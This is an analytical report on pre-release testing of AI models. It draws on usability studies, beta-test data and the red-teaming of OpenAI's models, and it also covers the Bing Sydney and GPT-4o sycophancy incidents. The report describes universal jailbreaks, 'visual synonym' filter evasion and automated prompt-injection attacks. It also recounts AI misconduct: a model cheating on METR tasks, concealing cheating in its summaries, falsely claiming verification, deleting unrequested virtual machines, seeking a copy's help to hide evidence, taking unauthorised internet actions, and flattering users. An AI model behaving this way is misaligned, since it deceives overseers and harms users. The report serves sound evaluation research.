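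But the number of problems these experts report may understate their contribution. In another comparison, of three applications, work-domain experts also reported fewer items than usability experts, but their items received higher severity ratings on average, and the developers who continued work on the applications gave those items higher priority. This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether companies act on experts' feedback, although a high priority does not guarantee a successful repair. Developers may also have been more willing to trust people who did the job themselves.

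The Norwegian research institute SINTEF had work-domain experts inspect a handheld application for travelling sales staff and an in-vehicle system for emergency crews. SINTEF's *FLAMINKO* (2009) describes these inspections as cheap but reports that they missed important problems that user testing revealed. Another method, in which users tried the system and also reflected systematically on the experience, seemed better than ordinary user testing because it brought out more problems and had more influence on development. An AI company could copy this by letting early users do their own work with the model and then interviewing them, which would probably reveal more than asking them to grade a list of answers.

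### The evaluator effect

Comparisons between types of expert can mislead, because competent people of the same type also find different problems. Researchers call this the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, gave four evaluators the same four video recordings of people using a system. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found, only 20% were found by all four, and 46% were found by just one. They agreed more often about severe problems, of which 41% were found by all four and 22% by just one.

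*The evaluator effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies of three common evaluation methods. The average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement is the number of problems both evaluators report, divided by the number at least one of them reports. If two people each list ten problems and four appear on both lists, they agree on four out of sixteen, or 25%.

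The effect appeared with simple and complex systems and with novice and experienced evaluators. Hertzum and Jacobsen attribute it to vague goals, vague procedures and vague standards for what counts as a problem. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) found it again among experienced professionals. Nine of them watched the same moderated test sessions, and on average each reported 33% of the problems the nine found between them.

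Agreement between evaluators is usually low when they also work with different tasks and users. *Is What You See What You Get?*, from the research firm MeasuringU, reports average agreement of about 17% when researchers keep few conditions the same across evaluators. An AI preview is similar because each early user has different work to do.

All these figures depend on how researchers decide whether two complaints describe the same problem. One pharmacist might write that the medication table was wrong, and another that a weekly drug was listed as daily. Researchers could count these as one problem or two, depending on how strictly they match descriptions, so some of the measured disagreement may come from the matching.

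The evaluator effect is a serious objection to the simplest argument for expert early users. A pharmacist's report of a failure that the internal red team missed doesn't show that expertise helped, because an additional red team member would probably have found something new as well. To test whether expertise helped, the company could add the same number of non-experts and compare the results. It could also check whether the new findings required special knowledge, as the menu problem did in Nielsen's study. Recognizing the methotrexate error would require such knowledge, but noticing slow answers would not.

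Hertzum and Jacobsen recommend using several evaluators, and Nielsen's results suggest that they should also have different backgrounds. Adding evaluators of the same kind works well for faults that any of them might notice. Groups of three to five ordinary usability specialists found between 74% and 87% of the problems, whereas it took 14 students to find more than 75%. Adding evaluators helps much less when a fault lies outside their experience. Only 11% of the ordinary specialists noticed the problem with the menu's order, so five of them working separately would have had about a 44% chance of catching it, compared with about 92% for two telephone specialists. For the same reason, an AI company could hire many more general red teamers and still overlook the methotrexate error.

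### Beta tests and early installers

Software companies have long given unfinished "beta" versions to volunteers or selected users. Microsoft's data on Windows 7 show how these testers differ from later users. Li, Kivett and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing the Differences Between Pre- and Post- Release Versions of Software*, used automatic reports from 24,000 machines running one beta version, 34,000 running a later one and 1.4 million running the final release. They measured how often programs crashed or froze, and how often the whole system crashed, during the first seven hours of active use.

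Beta users ran more programs than later users did, probably because more of them were skilled with computers and willing to experiment. Running more programs leads to more failures. On the final release, machines that ran the most programs had about three times as many program crashes as machines that ran among the fewest. The busiest quarter of machines also had more varied failures, with crashes in about 75,000 different program modules, compared with about 42,000 for the least busy quarter. These results support giving early access to demanding users, since they are likely to run into a wider range of faults.

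Beta users are a poor guide to how often everyone else will have trouble. Even after allowing for repairs made before release, Microsoft's predictions of failure rates were wrong by about 36% when it used the first beta and about 89% when it used the later one. The team reweighted the beta machines to match the mix of machines running the final release, after excluding those on which the manufacturer had installed Windows. This made the predictions about 59% more accurate. The team took that mix from people who already had the finished product, so a company doing this before a launch would have to estimate it, perhaps from an earlier release.

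Li and colleagues also found that averages can hide local faults. In two of the language regions they studied, about 25% and 35% of the crashing modules appeared nowhere else. Microsoft considered it impractical to control who received its betas, partly because copies spread through file sharing. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has more control and could choose early users whose work resembles that of its future customers.

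Early customers' experience also depends on how a company releases its software. In *Interval quality*, Mockus and Weiss (2008) studied six releases of a large telecommunications system. They measured the probability that a customer would observe a failure within a certain time after release, and compared it with the usual measure, defect density, which is the number of defects relative to the amount of code. To their surprise, releases with a higher defect density tended to expose a customer to less risk of failure. They argue that a company can compensate for differences in the code by changing how quickly it releases a new version and by putting more staff on urgent repairs.

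Defect counts can mislead because they depend on how many people use the software. *Customer Quality Improvement of Software Systems* (Hackbarth, Mockus and colleagues, 2014) examined 272,000 installations and upgrades of one product from Avaya, a maker of business telephone systems. Customers found defects in proportion to the number of systems installed. A preview may therefore produce few reports only because few people took part.

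Avaya used a different measure, the share of newly installed systems on which the customer reported a serious defect within a few months. It counted only systems installed soon after a release, usually within seven months, because later customers benefit from fixes and smoother installations. Its standard for new releases was that no more than 2% of these early systems should have such a defect in their first three months. In 2013, 77% of the projects it tracked met this standard, up from 30% in 2011.

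Less than 1% of Avaya customers' service requests ended up as confirmed defects. For a request to get that far, a customer had to notice a problem and care enough to report it, support staff had to pass it on, and the developers had to agree that the software was at fault. Most of the other requests presumably had different causes, so the low figure does not mean that Avaya ignored good reports. But it does show that a large group of users creates a lot of sorting work. An AI company that opened a preview to thousands of people could easily overlook one pharmacist's report of a dangerous timetable.

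### Answers that vary from run to run

Windows could report a crash without the user doing anything. An AI company can likewise count refusals and technical errors automatically, which may help it find over-blocking, where safeguards stop harmless requests. But it has no reliable signal for an answer that is fluent but wrong. For those failures, the results from inspections are probably more useful than those from beta tests, because somebody has to recognise the error.

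Reproducing the error can also be difficult. The component placer's fault seemed irregular until the engineers connected it with yellow boards. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a pharmacist could submit the same prescription ten times and get the correct timetable nine times. If a developer tried it once and saw nothing wrong, the company might dismiss the report. The company therefore needs to run the pharmacist's exact prompt many times before deciding whether the fault is real and how common it is.

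This variation probably makes the evaluator effect larger. The evaluators in the study by Jacobsen and colleagues watched identical recordings, so their disagreements came from their own judgement. Two pharmacists using the same model might also disagree because they saw different answers. To measure differences in judgement alone, a company could ask both to assess the same saved conversations. Even then they might differ widely, as the ratings from users and annotators did in NIST's test of the television guide.

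The finding that specialists notice faults related to their own experience should still hold for AI, because it depends more on what people know than on how the software works. The recommended group sizes are much less likely to carry over. Nielsen's evaluators could read the whole banking dialogue, which had only eleven short statements. Nobody can read everything a language model might write, so a company should not expect three to five testers to find most of the model's faults.

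Avaya's later customers had fewer problems because the company had repaired the defects that earlier customers reported. AI companies have less reason to expect the same, because a repair may not cover every form of the fault. A company might retrain its model to handle methotrexate correctly and find that it still lists alendronate, a weekly osteoporosis tablet, under all seven days.

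## OpenAI's outside experts, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI has recruited outside experts to test its major models since 2022, when it was preparing the image generator DALL·E 2. For the early models, it has published a few examples of what the experts found and what it changed afterwards. Its account of GPT-5.6, released publicly in July 2026, is fuller. Several groups, including security specialists, a government institute and selected customers, tested that model within a few weeks of each other, which allows a rough comparison between them.

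### DALL·E 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI recruited different experts for different models, depending on which risks its staff wanted tested first. The staff gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power when testing GPT-4, but were more concerned with misleading pictures and bias for DALL·E 3. Ahmad and colleagues add that the right mix of experts can also depend on their age, gender, location and languages. They do not say how many people OpenAI recruited for each model.

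Testers' access depended on the purpose of the exercise. Some used the product as customers would, while others sent prompts from their own programs or worked on a platform that showed several answers side by side. OpenAI often let people test whatever they liked when it wanted to discover new risks, but chose the subject in more structured exercises.

In the DALL·E tests, red teamers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures with "visual synonyms", descriptions of permitted things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system.

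GPT-4o can hold a spoken conversation in one of several preset voices. Red teamers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Criminals could use this ability for fraud or impersonation. OpenAI added safeguards against it and built tests that detect when the model departs from its preset voice.

GPT-4's red teamers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI followed up with experiments in which one model encrypted or compressed a text and another tried to recover it.

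Of these findings, the imitated voice is the one an expert early user would most likely report, because it could come up in an ordinary conversation. Finding the visual synonyms required deliberately trying to defeat the filter. The encoding was an ability rather than a fault, and few customers would have thought it worth mentioning.

Ahmad and colleagues were OpenAI staff, and they chose examples in which their programme worked. They do not say whether the internal red team had missed these problems, or how many outside reports led to no change. The examples are therefore good evidence that OpenAI sometimes acted on outsiders' findings, but weak evidence that it needed outsiders to find these problems.

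OpenAI also turned the red teamers' work on DALL·E 3 into tests it could reuse for later launches. The red teamers had found gaps in DALL·E 3's handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these subjects, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts modeled on theirs. In DALL·E 3, a language model turns the user's request into instructions for the picture, so OpenAI used GPT-4 again to check whether that language model refused each bad request or rewrote it acceptably.

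### The groups that tested GPT-5.6

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI was particularly concerned that people would use the models for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, and it added several layers of safeguards. It trained the models to refuse prohibited requests. While Sol is writing an answer, a classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause the output. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, reads the conversation and determines whether to block the answer. OpenAI can also suspend an account that repeatedly makes suspicious requests.

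In cybersecurity, OpenAI worried most about universal jailbreaks. It reasoned that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and that a universal jailbreak would spare the attacker the slow, laborious work of finding a new trick for each one.

The table uses OpenAI's final system card and METR's report to compare the main groups that tested the models. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.

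| Group | What it could see | What it found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | OpenAI's own systems | A universal jailbreak that worked on 10% of test tasks | Strengthened the safeguards until that attack failed |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | The safeguards' reasoning and verdicts | Unpublished | Reports that it mitigated every finding |
| AISI | The same, plus the exact wording of the policies | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | Worked to reproduce and block each one |
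| METR | The model's full reasoning, and incidents from inside OpenAI | Frequent cheating on tasks | Noted that its own experiments broadly agreed |
| Preview customers | The nearly finished product | Nothing credited to them | Nothing recorded |

### Searching by machine

OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours on its automated search for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years on a single Nvidia A100 processor. It tested whether a jailbreak would be useful to an attacker by trying it on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks.

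The best jailbreak hardly affected the model's ability. With blocking off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks during OpenAI's first internal campaign. OpenAI then improved the safeguards, and this jailbreak's success rate fell to zero.

Automated systems can also outperform people at some attacks. OpenAI built one called GPT-Red, which is especially good at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page. In one prompt injection test, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human participants in 13%, according to OpenAI figures reported by IT Brief UK. OpenAI still considers human testers important for finding weaknesses, but says they work more slowly and produce too few examples for training.

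Automated search works well when a computer can check whether an attack has succeeded. On CyberGym, for example, it can check whether the model completed the task. To check the pharmacist's timetable, it would need a test that someone who knows about methotrexate had already written.

### The private organisations and AISI

The four private organisations got access 36 days before general release. OpenAI chose organisations that had worked on many of its launches because they already understood its rules and safeguards and could build on earlier attacks. But testers who know a company this well may come to share its assumptions about where the dangers lie.

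The experts saw much more than an attacker would. Their version of the model behaved like the product, but it also showed the safety reasoner's written reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts as they arrived. If a request failed, the experts could use this information to try again. They looked mainly for universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI first checked that an attack worked on several prohibited requests, then tried it on longer tasks to see whether it would help with a real operation.

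AISI had the same kinds of information and could also read the exact wording of the policies behind the safeguards. It found universal jailbreaks in every round of cyber testing, often within hours. Some of them let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, with no apparent loss of ability on public hacking benchmarks. These were the attacks that OpenAI most wanted to prevent.

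OpenAI expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks, and its stated aim was to make an attacker spend considerable time and effort finding one. A few hours seems to fall short of that aim, but an attacker without AISI's information would probably need longer. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much longer, though this matters a great deal to whether the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI also doesn't date AISI's rounds, so it is unclear which of them came after the automated search had strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI had reported the fall to zero by June 26, but at launch two weeks later, AISI still expected more testing to find jailbreaks similar to its own. This suggests that the system was still open to attacks other than the best one from the automated search, and that the repairs covered the particular jailbreaks AISI had reported better than they covered the underlying weakness.

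### Access or expertise

AISI had privileged information as well as expertise, and either might explain its success, so the result doesn't establish that its experts found what OpenAI's staff could not.

The information probably explains much of AISI's advantage over an ordinary attacker or an early customer, who would see only that the model had refused. It is a poor explanation for why AISI found any jailbreaks that OpenAI missed, because OpenAI built the safeguards and its staff could presumably see everything AISI saw.

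The remaining explanations are AISI's skill and the evaluator effect, since a second team at OpenAI might also have found new jailbreaks. The private organisations could be a useful comparison because they had nearly the same information as AISI. If they spent as much effort and found far fewer universal jailbreaks, AISI's skill or methods would be the most likely explanation. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to make this comparison.

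AISI's record suggests that skill matters. It took AISI six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its staff attack one model after another and build their own tools, so they have experience few customers could match.

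AISI's repeated success is unlikely to be luck, but it could be due to skill, access or both, because AISI often has access that others lack. As a trusted testing partner, it switches off developers' cyber filters altogether in some tests of what models can do. To measure the effects of skill and access separately, a company could give half of a group of specialists the privileged version and the other half the ordinary product, then do the same with a group of customers. OpenAI gave its specialists more information than its customers, so the GPT-5.6 results cannot show how much skill and access each contributed.

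Whatever the explanation, AISI's results give little support for using expert early users to find jailbreaks. A bank's security engineer in the limited preview might have been as skilled as AISI's staff, but would have had other work to do and less information.

### METR's finding of cheating

METR tried to measure how long a task Sol could complete by itself. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR's suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how consistently a model finishes each task, then estimates the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

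Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In one case, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
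|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of existing models on software and research tasks, based on the general trend in AI and other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied.

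OpenAI had found similar behaviour itself when its staff used Sol for their own work and when it ran the model on parts of earlier coding sessions. In both cases, Sol showed more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.5, although the rates remained low. In one incident, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and shut down work running on them. In another, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not.

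OpenAI attributed most of the increase to Sol's greater persistence and thought METR's result broadly agreed with its own. METR therefore mostly confirmed a failure OpenAI had already found, which is still useful because an outside test gives some protection against a company explaining away its own results. METR also showed how badly cheating could distort a measure of ability that many people rely on.

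OpenAI told METR privately that the internal incidents included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR made this public in its report, while OpenAI did not include it among the three examples in its system card. METR says that OpenAI's review of the report's text did not change any of METR's conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

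By contrast, Sol tried to cheat less often than GPT-5.5 in AISI's cyber evaluations, in 12% of samples compared with 15%. METR notes that the rate can depend on the instructions and the exact task wording, so a single outside test may poorly predict how often customers would see cheating.

Customers might not notice the cheating at all. In machine-learning tasks where AISI asked for impossibly good scores, Sol often described its own strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down or left it out in its summary for the user. AISI could read that reasoning, which preview customers couldn't. Even an expert customer who relied on the summary would have thought the work was honest, and would have had to inspect the code to find the cheating.

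Before launch, AISI also saw Sol respond to an impossible task by running code on an outside service with credentials it had found or been given, which set off a security alert. A more serious incident followed on July 28, after the public release. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and Sol took some, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI had switched off the developers' filters and allowed access to the open internet, so the public could not have used the models in this way. The behaviour behind the earlier alert resembles a milder form of what happened in July, but one impossible task was little evidence for predicting it.

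### Where evaluators added something new

Outside evaluators contributed more when they examined situations that OpenAI's main tests had not emphasised. OpenAI tested Sol against widely used, well-defended software to decide whether the model had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's risk framework. Sol found weaknesses but did not produce a complete attack.

AISI tested Sol on simulated company networks. Sol completed a 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, poorly defended networks if someone directed it to and it already had access. The simulations were simpler than real company networks, and nobody was defending them. Even so, a small business without a security team could learn more from this result than from OpenAI's tests on well-defended browsers.

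SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic biological risks, tested two early versions of Sol and another version with fewer restrictions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI had disabled its biological content filters so that testers could examine the model's abilities in more depth. The staff used benchmarks and also watched the model plan and carry out a long scientific task.

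SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory scientists with little computing experience, although it had important weaknesses in judgement and communication. OpenAI's High threshold in biology mainly concerns help for novices, whereas SecureBio drew attention to people who already have practical skills and lack only the computing skills. Someone familiar with biological research is well placed to notice this gap. OpenAI was already treating the model as High and reported no change in response to the finding.

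### A preview at the government's request

The limited preview of the GPT-5.6 models ran from June 26 to July 9. Partners could use the models through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or connect them to their own software. Before the preview, OpenAI told the US government about its plans and the models' abilities. The government asked for a limited preview, and OpenAI then told it who was taking part.

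OpenAI does not say that the government chose these partners or could reject them. Outside accounts give the government a larger role in the release as a whole. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the limit as the government's decision. Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* reports that the Department of Commerce, in coordination with the White House, had to approve the model before its general release. OpenAI could still have chosen the partners itself, but these accounts suggest it may not have been entirely free to refuse the request. Two weeks earlier, the government had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a cybersecurity jailbreak.

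OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but objected to making it permanent, because it kept the models from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. The company would have preferred a broader release, so the size of the group reflected the government's security concerns more than any plan to gather feedback.

OpenAI has not published a list of the partners. In *GPT 5.6 release*, the newsletter writer ndurner names three people with preview access, including the management scholar Ethan Mollick and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. If this is right, the group included some experts from outside computer security. But OpenAI described the partners as trusted, which doesn't mean they had unusual needs or did varied work.

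The government had prompted the preview, but OpenAI also used it to look for one kind of failure, in which safeguards stop legitimate customers from doing normal work. Over-blocking is a particular problem in cybersecurity because a defender testing a weakness may send much the same request as an attacker. OpenAI warned partners to expect some refusals and delays, and planned to use their feedback to reduce both before the wider release.

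Expert early users should be good at finding safeguards that block legitimate work. When a red teamer asks for help with an attack, a refusal shows that the safeguard works. A security engineer who gets the same refusal while trying to repair a bank's own code has found a fault, and knows how much work was lost. An internal team can write harmless requests to test for over-blocking, but it would have to think of the unusual ones that come up in other people's jobs.

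### Comparing the two system cards

OpenAI published a system card on each date, so the two can be compared for signs of what the preview customers contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) already covers the automated search, METR's finding of cheating, and the incidents among OpenAI's staff. The final card adds accounts of the private red-teaming organisations and AISI. Neither card attributes a finding to a preview customer.

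The final card adds a passage on over-blocking. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can interrupt harmless users. Users interrupted in ChatGPT or Codex can easily retry the request on a less capable model. OpenAI says it is starting cautiously and will relax the safeguards as it learns from real use.

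OpenAI had asked partners for feedback on this subject, so their complaints may have influenced the passage or the retry option. But OpenAI could have planned both before the preview. OpenAI doesn't say which harmless requests the safeguards had blocked, who reported them, or whether it stopped blocking any of them before launch.

Some of the figures also changed. OpenAI measured how much high-risk material its monitoring system caught in a set of difficult examples.

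| Examples of high-risk material | Caught, preview card | Caught, final card |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, overall | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Cybersecurity, users' prompts | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Cybersecurity, model's answers | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Biology, overall | 94.8% | 94.8% |

OpenAI had evidently either changed the cyber system or measured it again on different examples. The differences are small and go in both directions, and OpenAI doesn't explain them. They could come from work on the jailbreaks that red teamers were reporting, adjustments to reduce over-blocking, or something else.

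One clear improvement in over-blocking came too early for preview customers to have caused it. On a test of harmless biology requests, Sol answered acceptably 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had already reported this result on June 26 and attributes it to extra training examples. The result covers only the model's own refusals, so another safeguard could still block an acceptable answer to a biologist's question.

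Preview customers may have found problems even though the system card credits them with no findings. A system card mainly describes planned tests, and a customer's complaint might have gone to the staff responsible for Codex without reaching the people who wrote the card. Some customers may also have asked OpenAI not to describe their work. The preview lasted only 13 days, which left little time to notice a fault, report it and see the result in a published document.

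OpenAI named the problem it wanted customers to look for, gave them access and published a new system card at the end, but it did not identify any harmless task that the safeguards had blocked. Without such an example, nobody outside the company can tell whether a customer's report changed GPT-5.6 before its public release.

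## Warnings before launch that were not acted on: Bing Chat and GPT-4o

Companies seldom publish what people told them before a launch, but two launches went badly enough that earlier warnings became public. In November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about insults from a chatbot, and less than three months later Microsoft launched a newer version, Bing Chat. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, although some of the company's staff were uneasy about the update.

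The Bing Chat warning came from an ordinary customer and the GPT-4o warning from employees, not from expert early users. The cases are still useful because an expert's warning would have to get through the same support desks and influence the same launch decisions.

### A complaint from India

Microsoft began testing a chat feature for its Bing search engine in India in late 2020, under the codename Sydney. *You are irrelevant and doomed* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping firm Nomic, who believed Microsoft had also tried the chatbot in Indonesia. Nothing suggests that Microsoft chose the users for their expertise.

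On November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta posted a complaint on Microsoft's support forum titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving". According to The Decoder, Gupta had called Sophia, a humanoid robot, superior to Microsoft's chatbot, which then became rude. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". It called a plan to share screenshots "futile". *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, in which the chatbot called itself "perfect and superior" and rejected any feedback.

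Gupta was also rude, swearing at the chatbot and threatening it as the argument went on, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Some users of any search engine will get frustrated and swear at it, though Microsoft could have dismissed this exchange as an attempt to provoke a bad answer.

Besides Gupta, another user complained, writing that Microsoft should either remove the chatbot or fix it completely, according to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023). In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus found a further example in the thread dated December 5.

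A Microsoft customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Perhaps nobody had told her that the company was testing a chatbot. If so, she had no reason to think the complaint was important or to know who should see it.

Mollman could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic. The best evidence that they were is the date of the thread, which was on Microsoft's own website. Someone inventing the replies in November would have had to guess how Bing would behave in February.

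### The same behaviour after launch

Microsoft opened the new Bing to people on a waiting list in early February 2023. Within days, users were sharing hostile replies from the chatbot. Arab News' *Is Bing too belligerent?* (2023) describes a long conversation between the chatbot and an Associated Press reporter. That conversation resembled Gupta's in several ways.

| | Gupta, November 2022 | Associated Press, February 2023 |
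|---|---|---|
| What set it off | Praise for a rival robot | Questions about the chatbot's past mistakes |
| Insults | "Foolish or hopeless" | A comparison to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin |
| Reaction to criticism | Claimed that reporting it was useless | Threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods |
| Claims about itself | "Perfect and superior" | Claimed to generate facts and never falsehoods |

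In both cases the user challenged the chatbot and the argument escalated. Gupta's complaint gave less warning of some other behaviour, such as the chatbot telling Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and wanted to escape from the search engine.

Microsoft initially blamed Bing Chat's behavior on conversations of 15 or more questions, which it said could confuse the model. The Associated Press found that the chatbot became defensive after only a handful of questions about its mistakes. Microsoft also described the problem as one of tone, but Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thought this understated the problem because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others.

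Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a reasonable argument for trying a chatbot with real users, but Microsoft had already done so, and at least one of those users had found the problem and written it down.

### What Microsoft had noticed

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote after the launch that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Matsakis reports that he later acknowledged the team had apparently missed some cases. His account is probably the clearest evidence of how the team missed the warning. If it is right, the team had looked at feedback from the trial, but the forum posts either weren't included or didn't show up in the analysis.

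Microsoft's insiders appear to have missed this failure, by the standard set out earlier. They had been testing a version that behaved this way, and they seem to have had no record of it before an outsider complained. The evidence is incomplete because other Microsoft staff may have seen such replies and said nothing publicly.

Microsoft was paying attention to a different fault, inaccuracy. Jordi Ribas, the head of Bing, told the Associated Press that as late as November 2022 OpenAI's technology had not been good enough for search because it made things up. A Microsoft spokesperson said that lessons from India had influenced the new Bing, but did not say what they were. The trial may well have helped Microsoft make the answers more accurate, but someone checking the feedback for wrong answers could have overlooked a complaint that the chatbot was cruel.

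Matsakis thinks executives can be forgiven for not reading a few forum posts, but not for being surprised, because chatbots were already known to misbehave when provoked. In 2016, Microsoft had taken its chatbot Tay off Twitter in less than a day after it started posting racist messages. On this view, Microsoft did not need Gupta's complaint to know the danger existed. The complaint would still have been valuable because it showed that the chatbot Microsoft was about to launch had the problem.

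OpenAI had also urged Microsoft not to rush the release of a chatbot based on an unreleased version of GPT-4, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, according to The Tribune. OpenAI thought it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses. Some Microsoft employees, meanwhile, worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing.

If this report is accurate, a better route for customer complaints might not have changed the launch, because Microsoft went ahead despite a warning from the company that built the model. Gupta's screenshots could have made that warning more concrete, but Microsoft would still have been under pressure to launch before Google.

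### Whether the India trial had approval

Later reporting raised the question of whether Microsoft should have started the trial when it did. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. Microsoft says the companies established the board's processes in 2021. They also agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or later use in a product.

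*Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, from Windows Central, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without this board's approval. An independent member of OpenAI's board of directors learned about the test from an employee after a board meeting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended the meeting but had not mentioned the test.

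*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, describes a related dispute. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one.

When Microsoft launched the new Bing, its president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study the potential harms and find ways to measure and reduce them. Smith was describing work done before the public launch, so his statement could be true even if the India trial had skipped a review.

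It is also unclear whether Gupta was using GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesperson said only that Sydney was based on "earlier models", and the Associated Press named GPT-3.5 as the technology behind the new Bing. Gupta's complaint and the unapproved test may therefore have involved different models.

Even if the skipped review and the complaint concerned the same trial, a review held before the trial could not have considered a complaint that arose from it. But the board might have asked who would read users' complaints, and before the public launch, reviewers could have asked what the trial users had said. Skipping a review therefore matters partly because it removes an occasion for someone outside the product team to ask such questions.

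### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft acted within days of the hostile replies making the news. It temporarily capped the number of exchanges people could have with the chatbot, as Mollman reports. The chatbot also began ending conversations when people asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

The cap on conversation length fit Microsoft's explanation that long conversations were to blame, and the company could introduce it quickly without retraining the model. But it inconvenienced people who wanted longer conversations for harmless reasons, and it may not have prevented the milder defensiveness that the Associated Press had seen after a handful of questions.

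Microsoft could have introduced the same cap before the launch. The quick repair suggests that, at least for a temporary fix, the hard part was recognising the problem or prioritising it.

### How GPT-4o became more flattering

Bing Chat's insults were easy to recognise, but the GPT-4o update of April 2025 had nearly the opposite fault, which users were much less likely to complain about. It was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI found that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

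The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. The company first trains a model to imitate good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

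The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Which answer scores higher overall depends on how much weight user approval gets.

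| Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| One fifth | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Two fifths | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two separate changes each move a fifth of the weight to user approval, the honest answer still scores higher in tests of either change alone, but it scores lower when OpenAI combines them. The real update was more complicated, since not all the changes were reward signals, but somebody still has to test the finished combination for this fault.

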